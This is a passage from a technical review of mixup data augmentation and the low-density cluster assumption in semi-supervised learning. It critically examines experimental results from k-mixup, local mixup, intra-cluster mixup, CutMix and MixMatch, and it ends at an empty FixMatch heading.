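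The first experiments used three toy datasets with two classes and no noise. Ordinary training typically makes no errors on them, so mixing can only increase the error. At α = 16, raising k from 1 to 16 cut the error from 10.3% to 2.4% on a ring-shaped dataset, from 49.6% to 0.07% on four parallel bars, and from 37.4% to 0.3% on a spiral. The results support the geometric argument about oversmoothing, but they can't show that mixing across voids improves accuracy.

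The next table gives percentage errors on image datasets and one set of spoken commands, averaged over 20 runs. Each figure is the lowest among the settings tested.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Mixup | k-mixup, best k | k-mixup, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.6 | 4.18 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 3.70 | 3.29 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
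| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 11.6 | 11.53 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 18.91 | 20.45 | 18.31 | 18.31 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 3.37 | 2.93 | 2.78 | 2.93 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 38.50 | 37.58 | 35.67 | 35.67 |
| Speech Commands, LeNet | 12.26 | 11.43 | 10.32 | 10.32 |

The paper's summary lists mixup's error on CIFAR-100 as 18.91%, but that figure comes from ordinary training, which the paper counts as mixup with α = 0. Mixup itself had errors from 20.45% to 28.52%, which is surprisingly poor for a method that usually helps on CIFAR-100.

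The table makes k-mixup look better than it is because its settings were chosen for the lowest test error. The paper doesn't mention a separate validation set. On MNIST, the mixup result is the best of seven, one for each α, while the k-mixup result is the best of 42. The supplement suggests simpler ways to choose settings, such as fixing α at 1 and trying powers of two for k, but it justifies them with the same test results.

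The column for k = 16 is a fairer comparison because both methods have the same number of settings. However, Greenewald and colleagues chose 16 after seeing that it did well. In this column, the advantage over mixup falls from 0.10 to 0.02 percentage points on MNIST and disappears on SVHN. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it stays at 1.91 points, far more than the reported uncertainty of 0.06. Most of that gain depends on strong mixing, since the advantage was only 0.33 points at α = 1.

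### Results on small tables

Greenewald and colleagues also trained small networks on five tabular datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of standard test problems. They tried three values of α and five of k, again with 20 runs each. The last two columns below show averages over all three values of α, so they don't depend on picking the best α.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Mixup, best | k-mixup, best | Mixup, average | k = 16, average |
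|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 72.32 | 71.32 | 70.90 | 71.42 | 71.15 |
| Arrhythmia | 32.06 | 34.14 | 33.39 | 34.51 | 34.00 |
| Breast cancer | 11.25 | 10.32 | 8.63 | 11.02 | 9.58 |
| Iris | 4.10 | 6.00 | 2.50 | 6.57 | 3.40 |
| Phishing | 3.43 | 3.30 | 3.05 | 3.76 | 3.51 |

Even without selection, k-mixup with k = 16 had a lower error than mixup on all five datasets, but it beat ordinary training on only three. On Arrhythmia, ordinary training beat every mixing setting, including the best of the 12 k-mixup settings. That dataset has 279 features and only 452 rows, so the distance between two patients may be a poor guide to whether they have the same condition.

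The paper gives no error bars for these tables, and some results vary irregularly. On Arrhythmia at α = 0.1, the error is 34.1%, 36.1%, 34.3%, 35.6% and 33.4% for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Differences of a point or two on the smaller datasets could therefore be due to chance.

### Do the between-cluster pairs explain the gain?

If k-mixup makes predictions change more smoothly between classes, it should also make them more stable when inputs change slightly. Greenewald and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 test images, with a standard deviation of 14 on the usual 0-to-255 pixel scale. The error rate on these images was 37.9% with ordinary training, 25.9% with mixup and 21.6% with k-mixup (k = 16), both mixup methods using α = 10. Under a simple adversarial attack that could change each pixel by up to 8, the error rate was 48.6% with mixup and 43.3% with k-mixup. These results are consistent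 with smoother predictions, but we can't tell from them which pairs made the predictions smoother.

In a more direct control experiment, Greenewald and colleagues replaced the one-to-one matching on CIFAR-10 with a nearest-neighbour rule at k = 16, which they expected to leave almost no between-cluster pairs. Over 20 runs, the nearest-neighbour rule's error was 0.09 percentage points higher than mixup's. They took this as evidence that between-cluster pairs matter.

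This is weak support because the difference is small and the rule may not have removed those pairs. Distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to class on CIFAR-10, so an image's nearest neighbour among 16 others will often belong to a different class. For the same reason, it is doubtful that the cluster theorems describe k-mixup on these images.

Greenewald and colleagues also combined k-mixup with manifold mixup, matching examples at either the input or an early hidden layer. The combination's lowest error on CIFAR-10 was 4.25%, almost the same as manifold mixup's 4.26% and higher than the 4.02% from matching the original images. But they kept α fixed in this experiment, so higher values of k moved examples less.

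### Giving distant pairs less influence

Another approach keeps random pairs but gives distant ones less influence. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) describes such methods as a network of training examples with a weight for every pair. In local mixup, from *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality*, the weight multiplies the pair's contribution to the loss. The paper tested three rules: keep only each point's nearest neighbours, keep only pairs closer than a cut-off, or let the weight fall gradually as exp(−a × distance), where a is a setting.

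On two interlocking spirals, one per class, mixup and local mixup both had lower errors than ordinary training, and local mixup worked best with a distance cut-off that excluded most pairs. This dataset especially favours local mixing because long lines between points on one spiral often cross the other.

The results on images were different. Neither the cut-off nor the nearest-neighbour rule improved on mixup, or even on ordinary training. Only the gradual rule did:

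| Dataset | Ordinary training | Mixup | Local mixup, gradual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.98 | 4.13 | 4.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.20 | 6.36 | 5.97 |
| SVHN | 10.01 | 8.31 | 8.20 |

These are percentage errors, and the value of a was again the one that gave the lowest test error. For CIFAR-10, that value was a = 0.003. In another of the paper's experiments, a cut-off of 50 units was enough to include every pair of CIFAR-10 images. If the scale was the same, even the most distant pairs kept at least 86% of full weight (e^(−0.003 × 50)), so the best version of local mixup was almost the same as mixup. Removing distant pairs lost the benefit of mixing.

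Greenewald and colleagues object that local mixup can't smooth predictions much between clusters, because it gives less weight to the pairs that cross voids and doesn't select better ones. The failure of the hard cut-offs fits this objection, but it also fits the simpler explanation that mixing each point with a wide variety of partners helps whether or not the lines between them cross a void.

In *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2025) trained one network only on pairs closer than the median distance in each batch and another only on pairs farther apart. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly, averaged over four runs.

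| Pairs used for mixing | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 94.69 | 73.47 |
| Nearest tenth | 95.70 | 75.40 |
| Farthest tenth | 95.58 | 77.30 |
| Nearest half | 95.88 | 77.66 |
| Farthest half | 95.58 | 78.74 |
| All (mixup) | 95.97 | 78.11 |

On CIFAR-10, the nearer pairs gave slightly higher accuracy, but the difference was no larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, the farther pairs gave higher accuracy, by about one point when comparing the nearer and farther halves and two points when comparing the nearest and farthest tenths. Nearer pairs therefore don't reliably give higher accuracy. However, the nearer half gave better calibration on both datasets, meaning the model's confidence was closer to how often it was right.

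Bouniot and colleagues concluded that a method should keep all the pairs but mix the distant ones less. Their method draws the mixing weight for each pair from its own Beta(τ, τ) distribution, with

τ = τₘₐₓ × exp(−(d − 1) / (2s²))

where d is the pair's squared distance divided by the batch average, and τₘₐₓ and s are settings. For images, they measure distance in the network's internal representation. With their usual settings, τₘₐₓ = 1 and s = 0.25, a pair whose squared distance is 20% below average has τ ≈ 5, and about two-thirds of its mixing weights lie between 0.35 and 0.65. For a pair 20% above average, τ ≈ 0.2, and about two-thirds of the weights lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Distant pairs thus produce mostly slight changes to real examples and few points in the middle of a void.

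The reasoning is that blends of distant points are more likely to have a wrong label. In support, Bouniot and colleagues proved a lower bound on the probability of a wrong label that grows with the distance between classes, though this doesn't prove that the probability itself grows. They also blended 10,000 pairs of test images and gave the blends to a network trained in the ordinary way. The farther apart the two images were, the less often the network gave the blend either image's label. This result doesn't establish what the correct labels should be.

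The method improved calibration more consistently than accuracy. With a 101-layer network on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from mixup's 77.5% to 78.2%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 5.8 to 2.2 percentage points. With a 50-layer network on ImageNet, accuracy was 76.2%, slightly below mixup's 76.6%, but the gap fell from 1.8 to 1.5 points. Bouniot and colleagues chose s by cross-validation on the CIFAR training images, so these comparisons avoid the selection problem in the k-mixup and local mixup results.

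### Mixing only within clusters

Mai and Lin (2025), in *Intra-Cluster Mixup*, went furthest and interpolated only between examples in the same cluster. They worked with complementary labels, which name a class an example does not belong to. Such labels can be cheaper to collect, because an annotator who can't identify a bird may still be sure it isn't a truck.

Complementary labels reverse the usual argument for mixing across classes. Suppose a photograph of a cat has the label "not a dog" and a photograph of a dog has the label "not a cat". Both labels are correct, but their blend has the label "not a dog and not a cat", which rules out the only two plausible answers. Mixing two cats labelled "not a dog" and "not a truck" avoids this conflict, because both labels are true of both images, and the combined label rules out two wrong classes instead of one. With ordinary labels, mixing two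 cats adds no information about their class because they already have the same label.

Mai and Lin found that mixup created false complementary labels on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 15.8%. Even when they used the true classes to filter out every false label, mixing within classes gave higher accuracy than mixing between classes (48.6% compared with 37.2%). This test used a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest.

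In practice the true classes are unknown, so their method uses clusters instead. It extracts features with SimSiam, a network that learns from unlabelled images. It then divides the training set into 50 clusters and mixes only examples from the same cluster. On CIFAR-10 with equal class sizes and one of the standard loss functions, accuracy was 65.5% without mixing, 67.1% with mixup and 79.1% with within-cluster mixing. With complementary labels from human annotators, the figures were 37.6%, 43.0% and 56.6%. Part of the gain may come from SimSiam, because the clusters add information that the mixup baseline doesn't have about which images are alike.

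The method depends on how well the clusters match the classes. With SimSiam, 3.2% of the mixed labels on CIFAR-10 were false. When Mai and Lin replaced it with two other networks that learn without labels, MoCo v3 and BYOL, the rate rose to 15–16%, about the same as for random pairs. Accuracy fell to 60.5% and 61.5%, lower than without mixing.

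## Measurements of whether real classes are separated by low density

Mai and Lin's within-cluster mixing helped only when the clusters matched the classes. If a dataset has labels, researchers can measure that match directly instead of inferring it from a classifier's score.

### Four ways to measure separation

- Smallest distance between classes: find the two closest examples with different labels. A large distance means that the sample has a gap between the classes.
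- Nearest-neighbour agreement: count how often an example's closest neighbour has the same label.
- Density along a path: move in small steps from an example of one class to an example of another, and estimate at each step how common such inputs are. Low-density separation predicts a dip where the label changes.
- Agreement between clustering and labels: group the data with an algorithm that doesn't use the labels, then compare the groups with the classes.

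Classes can be separated by a gap even when an example's nearest neighbour belongs to another class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an example can be far from every other class and even farther from the rest of its own. Suppose class A has points at 0 and 10 on a line, and class B has points at 13 and 14. The classes are 3 units apart, but the nearest neighbour of the point at 10 belongs to B. This often happens with photographs. On CIFAR-10, a test image's nearest training image by pixel distance belongs to a different class more than half the time.

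For the fourth measure, *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (2026) lists three common scores. Clustering accuracy matches each cluster with one class and gives the share of points that belong to the class matched with their cluster. The adjusted Rand index counts the pairs of points that the clusters and the classes both put together or both keep apart, then corrects for chance. Normalised mutual information measures how much one grouping reveals about the other. All three equal 1 for a perfect match.

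These scores penalise a class for having several clusters, which the cluster assumption allows, so a low score doesn't establish that different classes share a cluster. In the USPS task of separating digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, suppose all ten digits were equally common and an algorithm put each digit in its own cluster. Every cluster would contain a single class, as the assumption requires, yet the clustering accuracy would be 20%, the adjusted Rand index about 0.20 and the normalised mutual information about 0.55.

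### Smallest distances in image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest distance between classes in four image datasets. They wanted to know whether a classifier has to give up accuracy to resist adversarial attacks, as it would if images from different classes were almost identical. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the datasets, Restricted ImageNet, contains images from a subset of ImageNet's classes.

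| Dataset | Closest training images from different classes | Closest test and training images from different classes | Typical attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

On CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ in some pixel value by at least 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 54 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A typical attack changes each value by at most 8 steps. In all four datasets measured, the smallest distance between classes is more than twice the attack size, so attacks of that size can't turn two images from different classes into the same image.

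The smallest distance between classes in each dataset depends on a single pair of images. SVHN contains one image twice with different labels, so its smallest distance is zero. Yang and colleagues got 0.094 after removing three of the 73,257 training images. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. Yang and colleagues also note that standard datasets are quite clean and contain few dogs that look like cats. Some of the separation may therefore come from how people selected the images.

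A gap also leaves room for predictions to change gradually. If classes A and B are at least 2r apart, Yang and colleagues define the score

f(x) = (distance from x to B − distance from x to A) / 2r

which is at least 1 on every example of A, at most −1 on every example of B, and zero halfway between the classes. It changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance, and its sign still gives the right class if an input moves by less than r. Mixup encourages a similarly gradual change, but the theorem only shows that such a function exists, not that training will find it. It also requires a gap between the full distributions, whereas the table describes samples.

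### Why a gap in a sample need not be a void

In any finite set of distinct images, the smallest distance between two images is greater than zero, whatever their labels. In many dimensions, this distance can be large even without any drop in density. An example is 50,000 points spread evenly over a 3,072-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, each given one of ten labels at random. This set has the same number of points, dimensions and classes as CIFAR-10's training set, but its density is constant across the cube and its labels are meaningless.

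The probability that two random points differ by at most t in every dimension is (2t − t²)³⁰⁷². About 1.1 billion pairs have different labels, so the closest of them should be about 0.92 apart, more than four times the distance between the closest such pair in CIFAR-10. Real pixels don't vary independently, so a cube with fewer dimensions is a fairer comparison. With only 30 dimensions, the closest pair would still be about 0.29 apart.

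None of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images came closer than 0.220 to a training image from another class, which suggests that fewer than about 0.03% of new images would. Yang and colleagues conclude that the classes may touch in the full distribution, but images close to another class are too rare to show up in the test set. This result doesn't show that the gap is related to the classes, because new points drawn uniformly from the cube would also stay far from the old ones. To link the gap to the classes, a study would have to compare it with the distances between images of the same class, or with the gap that remains after shuffling the labels.

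The difficulty, as in the theorems about gaps, is that points become sparser as the dimension rises. Cabannes and colleagues note that the amount of data needed to measure how a function changes between neighbouring points grows exponentially with the dimension.

*Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets* (Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues, 2025) describes a related effect, in which distances grow with the number of dimensions but their spread hardly changes. If each feature follows a standard normal distribution, two random points are on average 1.8 units apart in two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.9. In 3,072 dimensions, the average is about 78 and the standard deviation is 1. Most pairs are then almost equally far apart, which makes clusters hard to detect from distances alone.

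### Object boundaries in street scenes

Semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel with what it shows, such as road or car, allows a closer look at the boundary between classes. A network classifies each pixel from the patch of image around it. Sliding this patch across an image one pixel at a time traces a path through the input space that crosses a class boundary wherever the central pixel passes from one object to another.

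French, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised semantic segmentation needs strong, varied perturbations*, measured the distance between successive image patches in Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. They treated large distances as a sign of low density, so if low-density regions separated the classes, distances should be larger than average at object boundaries. With patches 225 pixels wide, a realistic size for a segmentation network, distance had little correlation with whether the class changed.

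This is because successive patches overlap almost completely. For a horizontal step, the squared distance between them is the sum of the squared differences between horizontally adjacent pixels across the whole patch. A sharp edge adds the same amount whether it lies at the centre of the patch or near its side, so the distance changes slowly across the image and does not jump when the edge reaches the central pixel.

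French and colleagues also took 1,000 patches beside class boundaries and measured the distance from each to the neighbouring patch across the boundary and to the most similar patch of the same class from any other image. The neighbouring patch was typically about a third as far away as the same-class patch. A classifier therefore has to separate each patch from its close neighbour while giving it the same label as the more distant patch.

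This is strong evidence against low-density separation in raw pixels for this task. However, it follows largely from the overlap between patches, so it doesn't extend to datasets in which each input is a separate photograph. Step size along one image is also only a rough guide to density, which depends on patches from all the images.

French and colleagues tested consistency training on toy data with two input features. When a gap separated the two classes, training with random noise moved the boundary into the gap. When the unlabelled points were spread evenly, the same training did more harm than good because it flattened predictions across the true boundary. They then used only perturbations that left a point at almost the same distance from the true boundary, and the model learned that boundary well. In practice the true boundary is unknown, so a method needs perturbations that are unlikely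 to cross it.

### Mixing with masks when there is no void

French and colleagues tested two such perturbations on real images and compared them with virtual adversarial training, ICT and standard augmentation, which shifts, flips and rescales images. Cutout blanks out a random rectangle, and the training loss ignores the pixels inside it. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one unlabelled image into another, along with a teacher network's predictions for those pixels.

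The table shows results on Pascal VOC, a varied set of photographs, and ISIC 2017, a set of skin lesion images. The score for each class is the area of overlap between the predicted and true regions, as a percentage of the total area they cover. The Pascal figures are averages over classes, and the ISIC figures are for the lesion class.

| Method | Pascal VOC, 1/100 of images labelled | Pascal VOC, 1/8 labelled | ISIC, 50 images labelled |
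|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 33.1 | 60.6 | 67.6 |
| Standard augmentation | 32.4 | 60.7 | 71.4 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 38.8 | 62.9 | 69.1 |
| ICT | 35.8 | 59.6 | 65.5 |
| Cutout | 48.7 | 66.8 | 68.8 |
| CutMix | 53.8 | 67.6 | 74.6 |

CutMix did best in all three columns. On Cityscapes, it raised the score from 44.4% to 51.2% with 100 labelled images, but made almost no difference when all 2,975 images were labelled. On Pascal VOC with one image in 100 labelled, it raised the scores of three other networks by between 22 and 31 percentage points.

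ICT, which averages whole images, gained 2.7 points in the first column and lost points in the other two. French and colleagues tuned the weight of each method's consistency loss on held-out Pascal images. They chose 0.01 for ICT and 1 for CutMix, so the best version of ICT used very little interpolation.

These results are consistent with the argument that ICT needs voids between classes, but they don't isolate that cause. Averaging two street scenes also produces a less realistic image than pasting a rectangle from one into the other, and it gives most pixels a target that mixes two unrelated objects. CutMix never averages targets, because each pixel keeps the prediction from the image it came from. Cutout doesn't combine images, yet on Pascal VOC with the fewest labels it achieved about three-quarters of CutMix's gain. The success of masks is therefore not evidence for changing labels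 gradually between clusters.

### Separation in hidden layers

A low-density region between classes can appear in a network's hidden representations even if it is absent from the raw pixels. Ouali, Hudelot and Tami (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Consistency Training*, measured the distance from each location in an image to its eight neighbours, first using patches of raw pixels and then using the 2,048 numbers that a network's encoder computes for each location. On example images from Pascal VOC, the distances between encoder outputs were large along object boundaries, while the pixel distances didn't follow those boundaries.

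*Consistency Regularisation in Varying Contexts and Feature Perturbations for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) shows the same contrast in microscope images of tissue. Class boundaries matched low-density regions much better in the network's features than in the pixel colours.

Ouali and colleagues used this observation to design a training method that perturbs the encoder's output instead of the image, for example by adding noise or removing the most active regions. With 1,000 labelled images from Pascal VOC, the method scored 10 to 15 percentage points higher than training on the labelled images alone. That comparison shows that the unlabelled images helped. It doesn't show that perturbing hidden layers works better than perturbing pixels, and French and colleagues also made large gains by altering the images themselves.

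### When labels create the clusters

Ouali and colleagues measured distances between the encoder outputs of a network that had already learned segmentation from COCO, a large labelled dataset that includes all 20 of Pascal VOC's object classes. The network's final layers can give neighbouring pixels different classes only if the encoder outputs differ clearly across object boundaries, so training on labels rewards the separation they observed.

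A network with one input shows how this can happen. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the class changes at 0. There is no low-density region anywhere. Now suppose that training produces a hidden unit with the value

h = 1 / (1 + e^(−10x))

About 78% of the inputs then have a hidden value within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, and the other 22% are spread between 0.1 and 0.9. The inputs are the same as before, but their hidden values now form two clusters with a sparse region at the class boundary.

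If the network had wrongly learned to switch classes at 0.3, the sparse region would have appeared there instead. A low-density method applied to these hidden values would not penalize the wrong boundary. Separation in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that it has found the right boundary, especially when it learned from few labels.

Measuring separation on new images partly solves this problem. A flexible network can separate even randomly labelled classes on its training images, but not on new ones, so good separation on new images is evidence that the labels have a learnable relationship with the inputs. It doesn't establish that a low-density region separated the classes before training, because new inputs to the hidden unit described above would form the same two clusters.

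This problem also affects *OCCAM* (2024), which reports that images from different classes of Tiny ImageNet are a non-zero distance apart in the features of the image networks ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and SwinV2-T. The standard versions of these networks learn from ImageNet labels, and Tiny ImageNet takes its classes from ImageNet. A non-zero distance is also weak evidence of an empty region between classes, for the same reasons as in Yang and colleagues' measurements.

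### Representations learned without labels

Networks pretrained without labels offer a better test, because labels can't have shaped their clusters directly. Many of these networks learn to give similar representations to an image and an altered copy, such as a crop or a recoloured version. A constraint prevents them from giving every image the same representation.

Cabannes and colleagues argue that this training relies on much the same assumption as semi-supervised learning, namely that useful labels change little where data are dense. The designer's choice of alterations determines which differences the network learns to ignore. If the copies differ in colour, the network may merge two classes that differ only in colour. Its clusters therefore reflect human decisions about what matters in an image, even though nobody supplied labels.

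How well clusters match classes also depends on the network. In Mai and Lin's experiment, SimSiam's clusters matched the CIFAR-10 classes far better than the clusters of two other networks trained without labels.

The EPFL Brbic Lab reports results for HUME, a method that infers classes from pretrained representations without labels. HUME keeps an image only if most candidate labellings give it the same class and most of its neighbours are in that class. Among the CIFAR-10 images it selected, the inferred classes were correct for all of a set of 40 and for 99.7% of a set of 4,000. These images are the most likely to lie well inside a cluster, so the result is good evidence that the cores of the clusters match the classes, but little evidence about the space between clusters.

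Text seems to form less clear clusters. Wan, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *TextClusterLab* that many real text datasets are unsuitable for testing clustering algorithms. They cite ambiguous boundaries between meanings, inconsistent clusters and the high dimensionality of embeddings (the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text).

A simple classifier's success with a representation doesn't show that low density separates the classes either, because a good representation can make classes easy to separate even when there is no low-density gap between them. Cabannes and colleagues trained small networks without labels on the two-moons dataset, then split each moon in half to make four classes. A linear classifier that used the learned representations was right 95% to 97% of the time, although two of the class boundaries each cut through a dense crescent.

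### Labels and clusters across 96 datasets

Tables avoid some of this circularity because people usually choose the columns before training a model. Researchers often use labeled public datasets to test clustering algorithms, so Jeon and colleagues examined how well the class labels matched the clusters in 96 of them. Most were tables, and the rest were images and text.

Their main measure starts from the Calinski–Harabasz index, which compares how far apart the class averages are with how far points lie from their own class average. The ordinary index also depends on the number of points, classes and dimensions, so they adjusted it to reduce these effects. The adjusted score is averaged over all pairs of classes and runs from 0 for random labels to 1 for the best possible match. They calibrated it using 34 people's judgements of whether scatterplots showed one cluster or more.

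To check the score, Jeon and colleagues ran nine clustering algorithms on every dataset and recorded the best agreement with the labels. They then ranked the datasets by this agreement and by several other measures. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical.

| Measure used to rank the datasets | Rank correlation with best clustering agreement |
|---|---|
| Adjusted Calinski–Harabasz index | 0.87 |
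| Ordinary Calinski–Harabasz index | 0.59 |
| Accuracy of a support vector machine | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of XGBoost | 0.45 |

XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and is popular for tabular data, was one of the most accurate classifiers in the study, but its accuracy was one of the worst indicators of how well the classes were clustered. It can separate two classes that touch within one cluster almost as well as two that are far apart. High accuracy on a table is therefore poor evidence that its classes are separated by low-density regions.

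The ranking of clustering algorithms depended on how well the datasets' labels matched the clusters. DBSCAN, which looks for connected dense regions, ranked first on the best-matched third of the datasets, but eighth of nine on the worst-matched third and on the full collection. The worst-matched third included Spambase (email features) and Hepatitis (patient records), both of which earlier studies had used to compare clustering algorithms.

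The labels usually had some relation to the positions of the points. When Jeon and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the labels in each dataset, the adjusted score tended to fall, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the expected and measured orders. Such a relation is much weaker than low-density separation, because even two heavily overlapping classes can have different average positions.

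The score can be low because two classes share a cluster, which violates the cluster assumption, or because one class has several clusters, which doesn't. The score also tends to be higher for compact, round clusters, so interlocking crescents could score badly even with a clear gap between them. Jeon and colleagues list clusters of other shapes as a subject for future work. The share of datasets with low scores would therefore overstate how often the assumption fails.

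Individual datasets show both kinds of mismatch between classes and clusters. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) describes a dataset with six classes but possibly only three clusters: one class was fairly well separated, two were mixed together, and the other three were mixed together. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) describes a single class, labelled "abnormal", that split into separate dense regions. The split appeared under two methods of reducing the data to fewer dimensions, t-SNE and principal component analysis. t-SNE can distort distances and create misleading gaps. Principal component analysis is more reliable here because it is a linear projection, so an empty strip in the projection means that a whole slab of the original space has no data points.

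Dropping columns can also improve the match. For each of the 96 datasets, Jeon and colleagues tried 1,000 random subsets of columns and kept the one with the highest adjusted score. The scores rose substantially overall, which suggests that irrelevant columns had hidden some of the cluster structure. But this search is again circular in a way, because it uses the labels to choose columns in which the classes look separate. With 1,000 attempts per dataset, some of the improvement could also be due to chance, particularly in small tables with many columns.

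## Training experiments on images

Density is hard to measure directly for images, so most of the evidence comes from training networks and comparing their accuracy. A network that also trains on unlabelled images should need fewer labels if image classes correspond to clusters. If mixup works by adding training points in the empty regions between clusters, mixing pairs from different clusters should help more than mixing other pairs.

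### Which pairs help

The most direct test is in the original mixup paper, where Zhang and colleagues trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 while changing which images they mixed and how they labelled the blends. They ran each variant with two strengths of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The table gives the lower of the two error rates and, for label smoothing and noise, uses the best of several settings. A near neighbour is one of the 200 training images closest to a given image.

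| Training images | Labels | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | Original | 5.18 |
| Blends of random pairs (mixup) | Mixed in the same proportions | 4.24 |
| Blends of near neighbours | Mixed in the same proportions | 4.98 |
| Blends of random pairs | Class of the image with the larger share | 5.17 |
| Blends of random pairs | The same, with label smoothing | 4.98 |
| Blends of random same-class pairs | Shared class | 5.23 |
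| Blends of same-class near neighbours | Shared class | 5.45 |
| Originals | Label smoothing | 5.02 |
| Originals with random noise | Original | 5.04 |

Mixing same-class pairs gave no improvement over ordinary training, which fits the claim that pairs from different classes matter. But mixing across classes wasn't enough by itself. When each blend of a random pair was labelled only with the class of its larger component, the error was 5.17%, even though the pairs came from different classes as often as they do in mixup.

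The other rows test whether mixup helps only by disturbing the inputs, as random noise does, or only by making labels less certain, as label smoothing does. Neither alternative worked as well as mixup. Combining mixed inputs with label smoothing still left the error 0.74 percentage points above mixup's. In that variant, the labels are soft but don't depend on the mixing weight, so most of mixup's gain seems to come from changing the label in step with the input. With 10,000 test images, an error rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

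The weaker result with near neighbours could be due to the shorter distances or to the smaller variety of partners, since each image has only 200 near neighbours but almost 50,000 possible random partners. Giving each image 200 partners chosen at random would help separate the two explanations. If the error stayed near 4.24%, the shorter distances would explain the weaker result, whereas a rise to about 5% would point to the loss of variety.

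The rows also don't show that the lines have to cross a low-density region, because two images of different classes may lie in regions with no gap between them. Testing this would require two groups of image pairs, matched by class and distance, with lines that cross a drop in density in only one group. The density estimate would have to come from a representation that doesn't depend on the labels.

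Zhang and colleagues' tests on hidden layers count against a simple version of the void explanation. Mixing at the first of five hidden positions gave an error of 4.44%, but mixing just before the final layer gave 5.15%, almost the same as ordinary training. Classes are usually better separated in late layers, so mixing there should have worked well if voids were the main reason for the gain. However, Zhang and colleagues note that late mixing also regularises the network less.

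Later comparisons only partly agree. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* reports that mixing different classes works better, but mixing within a class also improves on the baseline. The choice of baseline may explain the disagreement, since Zhang and colleagues' same-class mixing also beat ordinary training under the weaker weight decay, reducing error from 5.53% to 5.23%. In Bouniot and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, restricting mixing to near or distant pairs made little difference on CIFAR-10. Mai and Lin found a clear advantage for within-class mixing, but they used complementary labels, which reverse the usual argument.

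Selecting pairs can also change how often each class appears in training. If dogs make up 10% of a two-class dataset, they supply 10% of the images in random pairs but half of those in pairs that must contain both classes. Bouniot and colleagues cite Teney and co-workers (2023) as finding that this resampling accounts for much of the improvement from selective mixing methods. An experiment can control for this by training on the same selected pairs without mixing them.

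Mixup can also help when the training labels don't follow clusters. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of CIFAR-10's training labels with random ones, so similar images often had different labels. After 200 passes through the data, test error was 44.6% with ordinary training and 12.7% with mixup. The ordinary network had memorised more than 99% of the corrupted labels, and the mixup network about 14%. The true classes may still have followed clusters, since the test labels were intact, but mixup's resistance to memorising corrupted labels is enough to explain this gain.

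### Perturbing unlabelled images

In semi-supervised learning, mixing images is one of several ways to perturb them. Another is virtual adversarial training, which uses the small change that alters the prediction most. It is a form of low-density separation and requires no interpolation or knowledge of what the images show.

Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *MixMatch*, combined mixing with several earlier ideas. Each training step works as follows:

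1. Make two altered copies of each unlabelled image with random flips and crops, and average the network's predictions for them.
2. Sharpen the average by squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog becomes 69% and 31%.
3. Pool the labelled and unlabelled images, and mix each with a random partner from the pool. The original image always gets the larger share.
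4. Train on the mixed images and labels.

Sharpening plays the same role as entropy minimisation. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, MixMatch had an error rate of 11.1%, compared with 36.0% for virtual adversarial training, the next best method. Berthelot and colleagues then removed parts of the method. These are percentage errors from that experiment:

| Version | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
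| MixMatch | 11.80 | 6.00 |
| No mixing | 39.11 | 10.97 |
| Mixing labelled images only | 32.16 | 9.22 |
| Mixing unlabelled images only | 12.35 | 6.83 |
| No sharpening | 27.83 | 10.59 |
| ICT | 38.60 | 6.81 |

Nearly all of MixMatch's gain from mixing comes from mixing unlabelled images, which is the strongest result in favour of interpolation in semi-supervised learning. But interpolation alone wasn't enough. ICT, which also interpolates between unlabelled images but doesn't sharpen its targets, did about as badly with 250 labels as MixMatch without mixing. The MixMatch experiment removed mixing without replacing it, leaving only flips and crops, so it shows that MixMatch needs a stronger perturbation than these but doesn't show that the perturbation has to be interpolation.

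### FixMatch

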